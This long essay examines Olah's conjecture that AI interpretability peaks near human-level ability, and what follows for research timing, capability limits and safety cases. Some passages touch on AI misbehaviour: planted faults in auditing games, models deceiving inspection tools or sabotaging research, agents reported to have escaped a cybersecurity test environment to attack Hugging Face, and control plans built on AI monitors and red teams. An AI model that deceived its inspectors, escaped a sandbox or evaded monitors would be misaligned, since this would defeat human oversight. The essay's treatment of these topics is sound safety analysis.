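# If AI Interpretability Peaks: Capability Limits, Research Timing and Expiring Safety Cases

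## The idea that AI models are easiest to understand at a middle level of ability

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model. The word also refers to how well people can understand a given model. One conjecture from within the field is that, past the very simplest models, AI systems become easier to understand as they improve, up to about human level, and then become harder again. Interpretability in the second sense would then peak at about human level, whereas one might expect it to fall steadily because better models tend to be larger and more complicated.

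The conjecture comes from Chris Olah, who has worked on interpretability at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic. He drew it as a curve for a talk in about 2017. Evan Hubinger (2019) brought it to a wider audience in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post that Olah called a pretty accurate description of his views at the time. In a later comment on another post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah described the curve as a vague idea that may or may not be true and asked people not to take it too seriously.

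### Reading a network from the inside

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. In a typical design, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A large model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs are right. The weights aren't written by hand, so when training ends, nobody knows what any particular one is for.

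People can sometimes find the rule a network has learned. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found a neuron in one of its later layers that fires for cars. The neuron draws on earlier neurons that respond to windows and wheels, and it fires when windows appear in the upper part of a patch of the image and wheels in the lower part. This rule is easy to understand, and it is encoded in the network's weights. The researchers use the word "feature" for a property such as "wheel" that the network picks out, and "circuit" for a set of features together with the weights that join them.

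An interpretation like this can be wrong, so the researchers tested one. For a family of neurons that seemed to respond to curves, they generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture that activated one neuron, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set the weights by hand, using only their account of how the circuit worked, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

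Hubinger reports that Olah's larger hope was to do this for a whole network, through a sort of reverse compilation that turns the weights into code a person can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the model. In the comments under Hubinger's post, Gabriel Goh, then a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, proposed a working test of faithfulness, which is that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy.

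The obstacle that has most shaped the field is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to follow. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. They attributed such neurons to superposition, meaning that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons mix several.

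In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose by training a tiny network to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The recovered list is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the original list, W is the table of weights that compresses it, b is a set of constants and ReLU turns negative values into zero. When the network had to compress five features into two numbers, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were common, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it began to store extra features in directions that were not at right angles. This causes interference, since one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. If features seldom occur together, the interference does little harm, and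 the gain can be large because a space of many dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles than exactly so.

Researchers now dispute how much of this happens in the neurons of real models. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has withdrawn that essay's main example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something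 like superposition occurs in the channel that carries information between a language model's layers, but not in its neurons.

### Four stretches of the curve

Olah's graph plots a model's interpretability against its strength. The line starts high because the weakest models are easy to understand. Linear regression, which predicts one number as a weighted sum of others, is about as simple as a model gets. If a linear model of house prices adds 3,000 dollars for every square metre, that number explains how floor area affects its predictions.

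The line then drops into the valley of confused abstractions. According to Hubinger, Olah's explanation is that a weak model lacks the capacity to express the concepts its task requires, so it has to rely on muddled ones that don't quite match them. For example, an image classifier too small to represent a car might learn one neuron for shiny patches low in the picture, another for grey backgrounds, and a rule that adds the two unless there is fur nearby. In a later comment under the post on the valley, Olah stressed that such a mixture of bad rules of thumb is much more complicated than the right concept would be. The argument depends on this claim because it explains why a more capable model could be easier to understand even though it is bigger.

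In the next stage, models become easier to understand as their ability grows. Olah had found that stronger image networks tended to have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue until around human-level performance. These clearer concepts, called crisp abstractions, match ones that people already have, so a neuron for cars needs little explanation once someone has found it.

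Past human level the line falls again, this time because the model's concepts, though still clear, are ones people do not have. Olah and colleagues found a mild case in InceptionV1, where some neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons confused the team at first, but turned out to detect the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not anticipated such a feature, but came to think it simple and elegant. An alien abstraction in Olah's sense would be similar but further from anything the reader knows.

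The evidence for these stretches is uneven. In the comment under the post on the valley, Olah listed the observations behind the graph. All of them came from informal inspection of image models, and all concerned the drop into the valley or the climb out of it. He listed none of the final decline, which matters most for policy. He also offered other explanations for the valley. Weak models may have memorised quirks of their training data, they may for some reason have more superposition, or the pattern may be specific to vision. He suspected a mix of these, and thought superposition was the main factor in language models. If he is right, how readable a language model is depends on how tightly it packs its concepts, and a more capable model need not be easier to understand. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the valley exists in language models at all.

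The graph also puts every model on a single scale of capability, but "about human level" is not a single point on that scale for a model with uneven abilities. The same post notes this problem with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that was already superhuman in some respects and well short of human in others.

Hubinger concluded from the curve that interpretability should stay useful up to and including artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as people across all kinds of tasks), though perhaps not very far past it. He suspected that even the curve's final decline was an artefact of having a human interpret the models.

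### What the vertical axis measures

"Interpretability" on the vertical axis could mean the share of a model that people understand, the total amount they understand, or the effort each new finding takes. These measures can change in different directions. Suppose a research group studies five models of rising capability and can count the separate mechanisms in each, which is a generous assumption.

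| Model | Mechanisms in the model | Mechanisms understood | Share understood | Hours per mechanism understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% | 6 |
| C | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 3 |
| D | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 8 |
| E | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 40 |

All the figures are invented. By share, the peak is at model B, where the group understands half of what there is. By effort it is at C, where a finding takes three hours. By total it is at D, about which the group knows more than about any other model, although nine tenths of D remains dark. (The group spent far more hours on D than on C, which is how the total could rise while each finding became dearer.)

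Which of these measures matters depends on what the understanding is for. Someone who has to rule out a dangerous mechanism anywhere in the model needs to understand a high share of it, because the mechanism could be in the part nobody has understood. For that purpose, capability should be limited to B, and D is already far too strong. Someone who wants to learn as much as possible from models would rather work on D. A small team with one suspicious behaviour to explain cares mainly about how many hours the work takes. The field's own aims have shifted between these purposes. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, which requires a high share. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the team's work shifted towards present-day safety problems, such as tracing the cause of a particular misbehaviour.

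A commenter on the post about the valley used the distinction to defend the curve against Nanda's doubt. People may understand nearly everything a tiny language model does, but it does very little. The amount of capability they understand could still dip and then rise to a peak in larger models, even as the share they understand keeps shrinking.

Measurements on real models show a similar pattern, in which the share falls while the total rises. In November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons a language model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. It compared versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while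 the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Neither figure measures understanding directly, but explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron would involve a smaller fraction of the larger model and about twenty times as many neurons.

Olah's comments support the reading in terms of effort, at least for the decline. A commenter under Hubinger's post asked where on the graph Olah would put AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go far better than any person. Olah said he could only speculate without examining the program, but he thought it probably had abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could understand them with effort. On the downward slope, he expected to find abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but that "take more and more effort to understand".

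Olah pictured models past the peak as harder to understand, but not impossible. A group with more people, more time or better tools could continue past that point, and how far it got would depend on how steeply the difficulty rose, which Olah did not estimate. The curve also leaves out one source of difficulty. In a review under the same post, Daniel Filan pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from the machinery. People find human concepts easy, yet neuroscientists struggle to read them off the wiring of a brain. Olah's reasons for the shape of the curve concern how clear and familiar a model's concepts are. The work of finding those concepts among billions of weights could keep growing with model size along the whole curve, and might outweigh the gain in clarity before models reach human level.

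### Three proposals

If there is a peak all the same, three proposals could follow from it. Hubinger's post makes none of them, and most people who call for limits on AI capability give reasons unrelated to the curve.

Researchers could do as much interpretability work as possible before models pass the peak, while each finding takes little effort. This makes sense only if the peak still lies ahead and lessons from readable models carry over to the stranger ones that follow. Working now must also be better than waiting for tools, including AI systems that do the interpreting, that might make the same findings easier later.

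Developers or governments could keep capability near the level where models are easiest to understand, by declining to train, use or release models much above it. Someone would have to recognise that level in time, and the understanding possible there would have to be good enough to make models safe. It might not be, because even the models that are easiest to understand might still be mostly not understood. The limit would also have to withstand competition for long enough to be worthwhile.

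Finally, developers and regulators could attach an expiry condition to any safety case that relies on interpretability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A model with fixed weights does not become harder to interpret over time, so this proposal assumes that developers will keep updating their models or will apply an old argument to new ones. It also assumes that the safety case depends substantially on the interpretability evidence, and that this evidence could become outdated without anyone noticing. Someone must also have the power to withdraw a model if the expiry date arrives and nobody can renew the case.

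## The case for doing interpretability research before the peak

If models become harder to understand past some level of capability, research postponed until after that point will yield fewer findings for the same effort. Suppose a finding about a model at the peak takes a researcher one month, and a comparable finding about a model well past it takes five. In ten months, the researcher could make ten findings about the first model or two about the second. The argument concerns effort per finding, so it doesn't depend on what share of a model anyone understands.

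As stated, the argument for early research has a gap, because a developer that keeps the peak model's weights could let researchers study it ten years later with no more difficulty than before. Delay does harm only if the findings have to help with newer models, and in that case the argument is much stronger. After the peak, a group that has learned most of one model's alien abstractions has to learn only the new ones in its successor. A group that starts three generations late has to learn all of them at once, when the newest model is already in use. The late group needs more work for each finding and gets it after the developer has made the decision it should have informed.

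### How the value of work changes with time

How much this should count depends on what else changes while people wait. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed the general case for threats to humanity's survival in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Owen Cotton-Barratt added uncertainty about the deadline in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Both wrote before Olah drew his graph, and neither discusses interpretability, but their reasoning applies to any work that has to be ready by an uncertain date.

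Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to tell what would help. He imagines a researcher who works for a decade on making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another part of AI was the critical one, or that mainstream researchers were going to do the work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on. She might also have had better tools, which matters more if AI systems can one day do the research themselves.

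Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Ord uses "course setting" to mean finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. The sooner this happens, the less effort is wasted. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill or organisation, such as a university degree, which is useful for more years if it comes early in a career. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting people who recruit others. Ord thinks one early hour of this could well yield a hundred hours later, though a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

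Ord also points to serial depth, the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect, since examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Interpretability may need longer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts that the company began interpretability work on language models in 2021 and was soon held up for a while by superposition. It made progress with sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of neurons with a single clear meaning. The team needed these features before it could trace how one leads to another, as when "Dallas" sets off "Texas" and then "Austin". The whole sequence took about four years, and hiring more people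 for the last step would not have helped while the earlier ones were missing.

Ord roughly estimated that research on a specific risk could have less than a tenth of the value if done early rather than later, while early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. In 2014 he therefore recommended a decade of putting more work into direction, skills and growth, followed by more research on specific risks. He made an exception for early research that helps show whether a risk is credible, or that wins enough academic respect to draw others in.

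That advice assumed plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. His more recent essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for the full range of possible dates. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he recommended a balanced portfolio of work, though he granted that preparing for an early date is more concrete and more neglected.

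Cotton-Barratt argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort they put in, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to that chance. One extra unit of effort then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort before the deadline. An extra unit therefore adds more when the problem is neglected or the deadline is early, because x is smaller.

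He compared two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years, and L is the same problem if it takes 20 to 70 years. The value of an extra unit of work on S, relative to one on L, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort people will devote to the problem before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much, although that scenario was only about a fifth as likely.

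His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that anyone who raises the total by 1% today also leaves it 1% higher at the deadline. The length of time available then no longer matters, and the value becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where h is the work already done on each problem. With a median of 3 for the second ratio, the answer is 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates behind them also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for r(L)/r(S), so using a different person's estimates could reverse the result.

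The same reasoning works with the peak as the deadline. If the peak comes after the field has done 100 researcher-years of work, an extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to the chance of success as it would if the peak came after 1,000. Even if the early peak is only a fifth as likely as the late one, preparing for it is worth twice as much. People who don't know where the peak lies therefore have some reason to act as though it were close, if they can do anything useful that early.

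### Ten units of effort

The shape of the curve makes that last condition harder to meet. Models on the way up to the peak still contain confused abstractions, so findings about them also take a lot of effort. Those findings may not hold for later models, because a better model is likely to replace a confused concept with the right one. In the table, a team has 10 units of effort to use at one of three times. All the figures are invented.

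| When the team works | Effort per finding | Findings | Share still valid one generation later | Lasting findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the peak | 3 | 3.3 | 40% | 1.3 |
| At the peak | 1 | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Well past the peak | 5 | 2 | 70% | 1.4 |

The team gets about five times as much from work at the peak as from work before it, and starting too early wastes about as much effort as starting too late. This comparison overstates the value of the early work. If the next generation of models is the one at the peak, the early findings have to survive a second change of models to be useful past the peak, and only 0.9 of them remain. Taken alone, the curve gives anyone on the rising side a reason to wait for the peak.

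Early work can still be worthwhile if it makes research at the peak more efficient. Suppose the team can spend 10 units now or save them for the peak, when the rest of the field will have 100 units. If the team saves, the field makes 110 findings at the peak, of which 77 last. If the team instead spends its units now on tools that everyone will use, those tools need to reduce the units required per finding by only a tenth to do slightly better, since 100 units at 0.9 per finding produce 111 findings. If the team expected to work alone at the peak, with 10 more units of its own, its tools would need to halve the units required per finding to match saving. Building tools early therefore makes most sense if the field grows and many people later use them.

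Saving resources for the peak is also less feasible than the example suggests, because researchers cannot store this year's working hours the way funders can store money. If those researchers would otherwise do unrelated work, early interpretability research is a gain if it reduces the field's later work at all. Even for money, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now.

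A short peak would strengthen the case for preparation. If models stay near the peak for a year, and the research takes four consecutive six-month stages, two of those stages have to be finished before the peak.

### What lasts and what goes stale

A catalogue of one model's features probably goes out of date faster than anything else the field produces. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to help label them. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so the catalogue would cover about 3% of the total at most. It also describes only one set of weights. Some of the features will have counterparts in the next model, but researchers will have to find them again.

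Tools last longer, though particular versions can go out of date within months. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers by measuring how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in a text. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had published a better version in *Circuits Updates*. The original gave every position equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new lens sorts the model's internal states into clusters, fits each one separately, and largely discards those that give poor readings. In their tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They released lenses already fitted to a model, which will become outdated along with it, and the code for making them, which may be useful for the next model.

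More elaborate tools do not necessarily last longer. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his Google DeepMind team's change of direction, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that someone was testing it. Simple steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, had worked better there than more complex methods. Nanda concluded that researchers should tie their work to proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. A good proxy task remains useful longer than the method that first does well on it, since researchers can try newer methods on the same problem.

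One example is the auditing game, described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another must work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. In 2025 Amodei reported a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one team planted a fault in a language model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. This doesn't establish that they needed the tools, but it does show that a test devised for image classifiers could still be useful on much more capable models six years later.

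Trained people are the most flexible product of early research. Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, whose experience tracing brain circuits or protein pathways could be as useful as a background in machine learning. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that direct work aimed at an early deadline also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if the deadline comes later than expected. A wrong guess about the date of the peak would then waste less effort than the ten-unit example suggests.

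### Amodei's two arguments about time

Amodei's April 2025 essay, the best-known call for urgency in the field, does not depend on a peak. It describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Developers could then scan a model for signs of deceit, change its training, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI scans.

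Counted from April 2025, his estimate gives a date between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after the systems he wanted to scan might exist. He therefore called for more researchers, and for export controls that might give democratic countries a lead, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. He also gave a nearer goal for Anthropic, which is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

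Amodei describes a race in which the deadline comes from the danger of powerful AI. Interpretability research could be just as easy after powerful AI arrives, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. On the peak argument, the research itself gets harder. If developers found another way to make powerful AI safe, most of the reason for Amodei's race would disappear, but models past the peak would still be just as hard to read. Amodei does remark that Anthropic's bigger models are even more complicated than the one with 30 million catalogued features, but he doesn't suggest that models become clearer before they become stranger. Olah commented on drafts of the essay, but its main argument doesn't use his curve.

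Anthropic does not appear to have said that it has met or dropped the 2027 goal. The closest evidence is Lindsey's account, dated 3 December 2026, of the interpretability team's shift towards present-day safety problems. Much of the new work should have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It includes monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and finding the causes of incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems. This shift is compatible with the goal, because a tool might detect most problems in a model without anyone understanding most of the model. But if interpretability could already detect most problems reliably, the team would presumably have fewer incidents to explain afterwards.

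Google DeepMind's team made a similar move earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues published in December 2025, reports that the team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly on the path to safe AGI. Both changes fit Ord's expectation that direct work becomes more valuable as a problem gets close enough to see clearly. The drawback, if a peak is near, is that two of the best-placed groups are putting less effort into full understanding just as it might be getting easier.

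By September 2026 Amodei was asking for time on different grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argues that developers should slow the growth of AI capability but not stop it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two with them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

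This looks like the rising side of Olah's curve, because researchers can learn more from better models, but Amodei's reason is different. He thinks the 2023 models lacked the behaviour researchers needed to study, regardless of how clear their internal concepts were. He also expects no later decline in what researchers can learn from models, and wants the extra time because the models' capabilities are becoming dangerous. He is discussing alignment research as a whole, including interpretability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, says that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

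Ord's distinctions suggest a limit to the point about 2023. The comparison with bacteria is an argument against early alignment experiments, but people could also have spent the time on training and tools. Amodei's own history of the field includes useful early work. Anthropic found basic copying and pattern-matching mechanisms, and encountered superposition, in language models older and weaker than those of 2023.

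### If the methods do not carry over

Early tools are of little use if they fail on later models, a problem interpretability researchers have already faced. When Anthropic's team tried to read single neurons in language models, as researchers had done in image models, the vast majority seemed to mix many unrelated words and concepts. Researchers reopened the question in 2026, but by then much of the field had turned to other methods because of that finding. Whichever side is right, some researchers spent years on tools that suited the models less well than they had hoped.

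One reply is that the more general products of interpretability research did carry over from image models to language models. Researchers kept the auditing game and the idea of features joined into circuits, and many of the researchers, including Olah, stayed too. A second reply is that researchers can test whether a tool carries over before the peak, by trying it on each new generation of models and dropping it when it fails. A method that has worked on three generations is more likely to work on the fourth than one fitted to a single model.

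The objection also applies to work at the peak, perhaps with more force. If Olah is right about alien abstractions, the change most likely to make old findings useless would come just after findings were easiest to produce. In the example with 10 units, the assumption that 70% of findings from the peak survive could be far too generous. Work at the peak would still produce more lasting findings than earlier work unless that share fell below about 13%, but at that rate few findings from either period would remain useful. Researchers would have to rely on what they had learned about making sense of unfamiliar concepts, as the team that studied InceptionV1 did on a small scale with the model's detectors for out-of-focus backgrounds.

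### If the research speeds up capabilities

Interpretability research could bring the peak forward and shorten the time that models spend near it, because someone who understands why a model works may be able to build a better one. In 2019 Olah accepted that his work would probably speed up capabilities to some extent. By Hubinger's account, he thought the main question was whether people who design models from an understanding of how they work can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. If they can, AI advances faster, but the field also shifts towards systems whose makers know why they work, which Olah expected to help alignment a great deal. If they can't, interpretability doesn't cause this speedup but is still useful for auditing. He was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh the harm.

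His answer links the harm to the benefit but measures neither, and circumstances have changed since he gave it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei attributes the faster progress since about the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that is right, the objection is weaker, because human insight into models may add comparatively little to the pace. Olah's hope is weaker too, because people who design models deliberately now face much stronger competition from automated development than they did in 2019.

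Commercial use is another way interpretability could speed up AI development. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in it too. This could bring the field more money and people, but it could also bring AI companies more customers and therefore more money to train stronger models.

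Interpretability research that speeds up capabilities shortens the time models spend near the peak. Suppose models would otherwise spend 24 months there, and a line of research makes capabilities grow 10% faster. The 24 months shrink to just under 22. If the same research also lets people make findings 30% faster, they still get about 18% more done before models move past the peak. They get less done only if the research speeds up capabilities more than understanding. That is more likely with work on why one network design outperforms another than with a set of models containing planted faults, which gives developers practice in finding problems but little help in building a stronger model.

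## The case for holding AI capability near the peak

Researchers could start interpretability work early and try to finish it before models pass the peak. Developers or governments could instead limit AI capability, which would give researchers years to study models at about the level where they are easiest to interpret. The best-developed proposals for stopping near human level are based on the fear that people will lose control of stronger systems, not on this argument. They still show what a limit at that level would involve and how much the interpretability argument could add to the case for one.

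### Training, internal use and release

A capability limit can apply to a model's training, its developer's internal use of it, or its release. A training limit forbids developers from training a model above a stated capability level. An internal-use limit allows the model to be trained but restricts what the developer may use it for, such as writing the company's code or helping to build the model's successor. A release limit prevents the developer from making the model available to customers and the public.

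Release limits protect against criminal misuse and against accidents in the many places where customers would run a model. They do little to prevent accidents at the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during a test, a release limit would not have prevented it, but a limit on internal use might have, if it covered tests. An internal-use limit also protects against slower harm, such as a model sabotaging research or passing its faults on to its successor.

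Only a training limit protects against thieves who copy the weights, or against a new chief executive who drops the company's internal rules, because it leaves no model to steal or misuse. It also gives up the most, since nobody can benefit from the model or study it. A developer cannot measure a model's capability before training it, so the limit has to rely on a forecast or on a stand-in such as the amount of computation.

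Banning only the release of models above the peak is close to the worst way to set a limit based on it. Suppose the peak is at 100 on some capability scale, and a developer trains models at 100, 120 and 145. It can release only the first, which people understand best, but it has every reason to use the other two internally because they write better code and do better research. The model at 145 will probably do much of the work on the next one. The developer would then be giving the model that people understand least access to its servers. Outside researchers would also lose the chance to examine that model, because it would not be released.

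Some existing commitments do cover development. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at "critical", the highest risk tier in its safety policies, until it could build better controls. It also reported that several outside safety experts believed the attack on Hugging Face might already have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Such a pledge lets a developer resume development once it is satisfied with its controls, which need not include any understanding of the model.

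*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends stricter rules for a single national project. Development would halt at defined thresholds and move to the next stage only with an affirmative safety case. A board with legal authority would decide whether to train new models and whether to expand a system's permissions, so it would control both training and internal use.

### When an inspectable model is worth more

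The argument for stopping at the peak is that the most useful model people can still inspect is worth more than a stronger one they can't. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* explains that inspection lets a developer find a dangerous fault before deploying a model, then discard that model and train another. Without inspection, the developer learns of the fault when the model causes harm. The post adds that this works only as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

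Suppose a developer can repair any fault it finds at little cost. The expected value of using a model is then

b − p(1 − d)L

where b is the benefit from the model, p is the chance that it has a dangerous fault, d is the chance that inspection finds the fault, and L is the loss if it doesn't. Take two models that each have a 10% chance of such a fault. One is at the peak, brings benefits worth 100, and has a fault that inspectors would find 80% of the time. The other is well past the peak and brings benefits worth 150, but inspectors would find its fault only 20% of the time. The first is worth 100 − 0.02L and the second 150 − 0.08L. All these figures are invented.

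The two values are equal when L is about 833. If the worst outcome is a botched software project with a loss of 200, the stronger model is the better choice, with a value of 134 against 96 for the model at the peak. If the loss is 2,000, the model at the peak is better, with a value of 60 against −10. If the loss is more than 5,000, both values are negative, and the developer should use neither model.

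The model at the peak is therefore the best choice only for losses between 833 and 5,000. People who propose capability limits are usually worried about much larger losses, up to human extinction. For losses that large, inspection at the peak has to work very well, not just better than at other levels. If inspectors found 99% of faults at the peak, the model there would be worth using for losses of up to 100,000. Olah's curve shows the capability level at which models are easiest to understand, but not how much of them people would understand there. If they would understand little, the same reasoning supports a limit well below the peak, or other safeguards alongside inspection.

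### Microscope AI

Olah has described an approach called microscope AI, which depends on being able to read the model. A developer trains a model to predict a large body of data but doesn't let it act. Researchers then use interpretability tools to find out what the model has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves or through some automated process. Hubinger's post illustrates the idea with Google Translate, which people ordinarily use as a tool for translating sentences. A microscope version would have an interface that showed them everything the system had implicitly learned about the languages.

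This limits how a developer uses a model but allows training one of any strength. Still, a model used as a microscope is useful only to the extent that people can extract what it knows, so developers who build microscopes have less reason than other developers to go far past the peak.

The best microscope would probably not be exactly at the peak, though. The most readable models are easy to read partly because their concepts match ones people already have. They could still contain new facts, such as a link between a familiar protein and a familiar disease, but few new ideas. The alien abstractions that Olah expects in stronger models take more effort to understand, but they are what a scientist would most like to learn. Since a scientist cares about the total amount people can read, not the share, the best microscope could be well past the capability level that suits a safety inspector.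 The unread part is less dangerous in a model that doesn't act, but some danger remains because anyone who obtains the weights could turn it into an agent with further training.

Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, which can do things directly, and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability. But *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds that if interpretability tools were really good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next, it might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time. That might be long enough to work out how to align agents, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage some other way. This is the closest the post comes to a case for holding back, and it doesn't connect the idea to the curve. The coalition would hold back because agents are dangerous, whether or not they are past a peak.

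### A pause at the level of top experts

The fullest current plan for stopping near human level comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) would arrive in 2030 without the agreement and in 2040 with it.

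Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes a ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise together at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they stop at what Daniel Kokotajlo calls top-expert-dominating AI. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes this as AI that is exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession. Developers may still copy and deploy these systems, so the halt mainly limits training. In the scenario, the economy grows so fast during the pause that governments cap the number of chips and robots to hold growth to about one doubling a year.

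The main reason for stopping at this level is that people could still guard the models. Alexander writes that the safety case rests primarily on control, meaning measures that would prevent a disaster even if the AIs wanted to cause one. The models run in secure data centres with network connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Red teams, including AIs trained to misbehave, keep attacking the defences to find gaps. The plan's supporters think this can't work for superintelligence but can work for systems about as able as the best people, because, according to Kokotajlo, human experts can still judge whether those systems' work is right.

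The project's *Alignment Roadmap*, a rough draft about a different scenario in which one company leads by 1 to 12 months, gives another reason for stopping. Past a certain level, smarter AIs might not speed up safety research, because people would have to hold them back until they had understood and checked the results. This is closer to the argument from the peak, since human understanding is the bottleneck. But here people struggle to understand the research the AIs produce, rather than the AIs' internal workings. A model could write proofs that nobody can follow while its internal workings were fairly easy to read, or the reverse.

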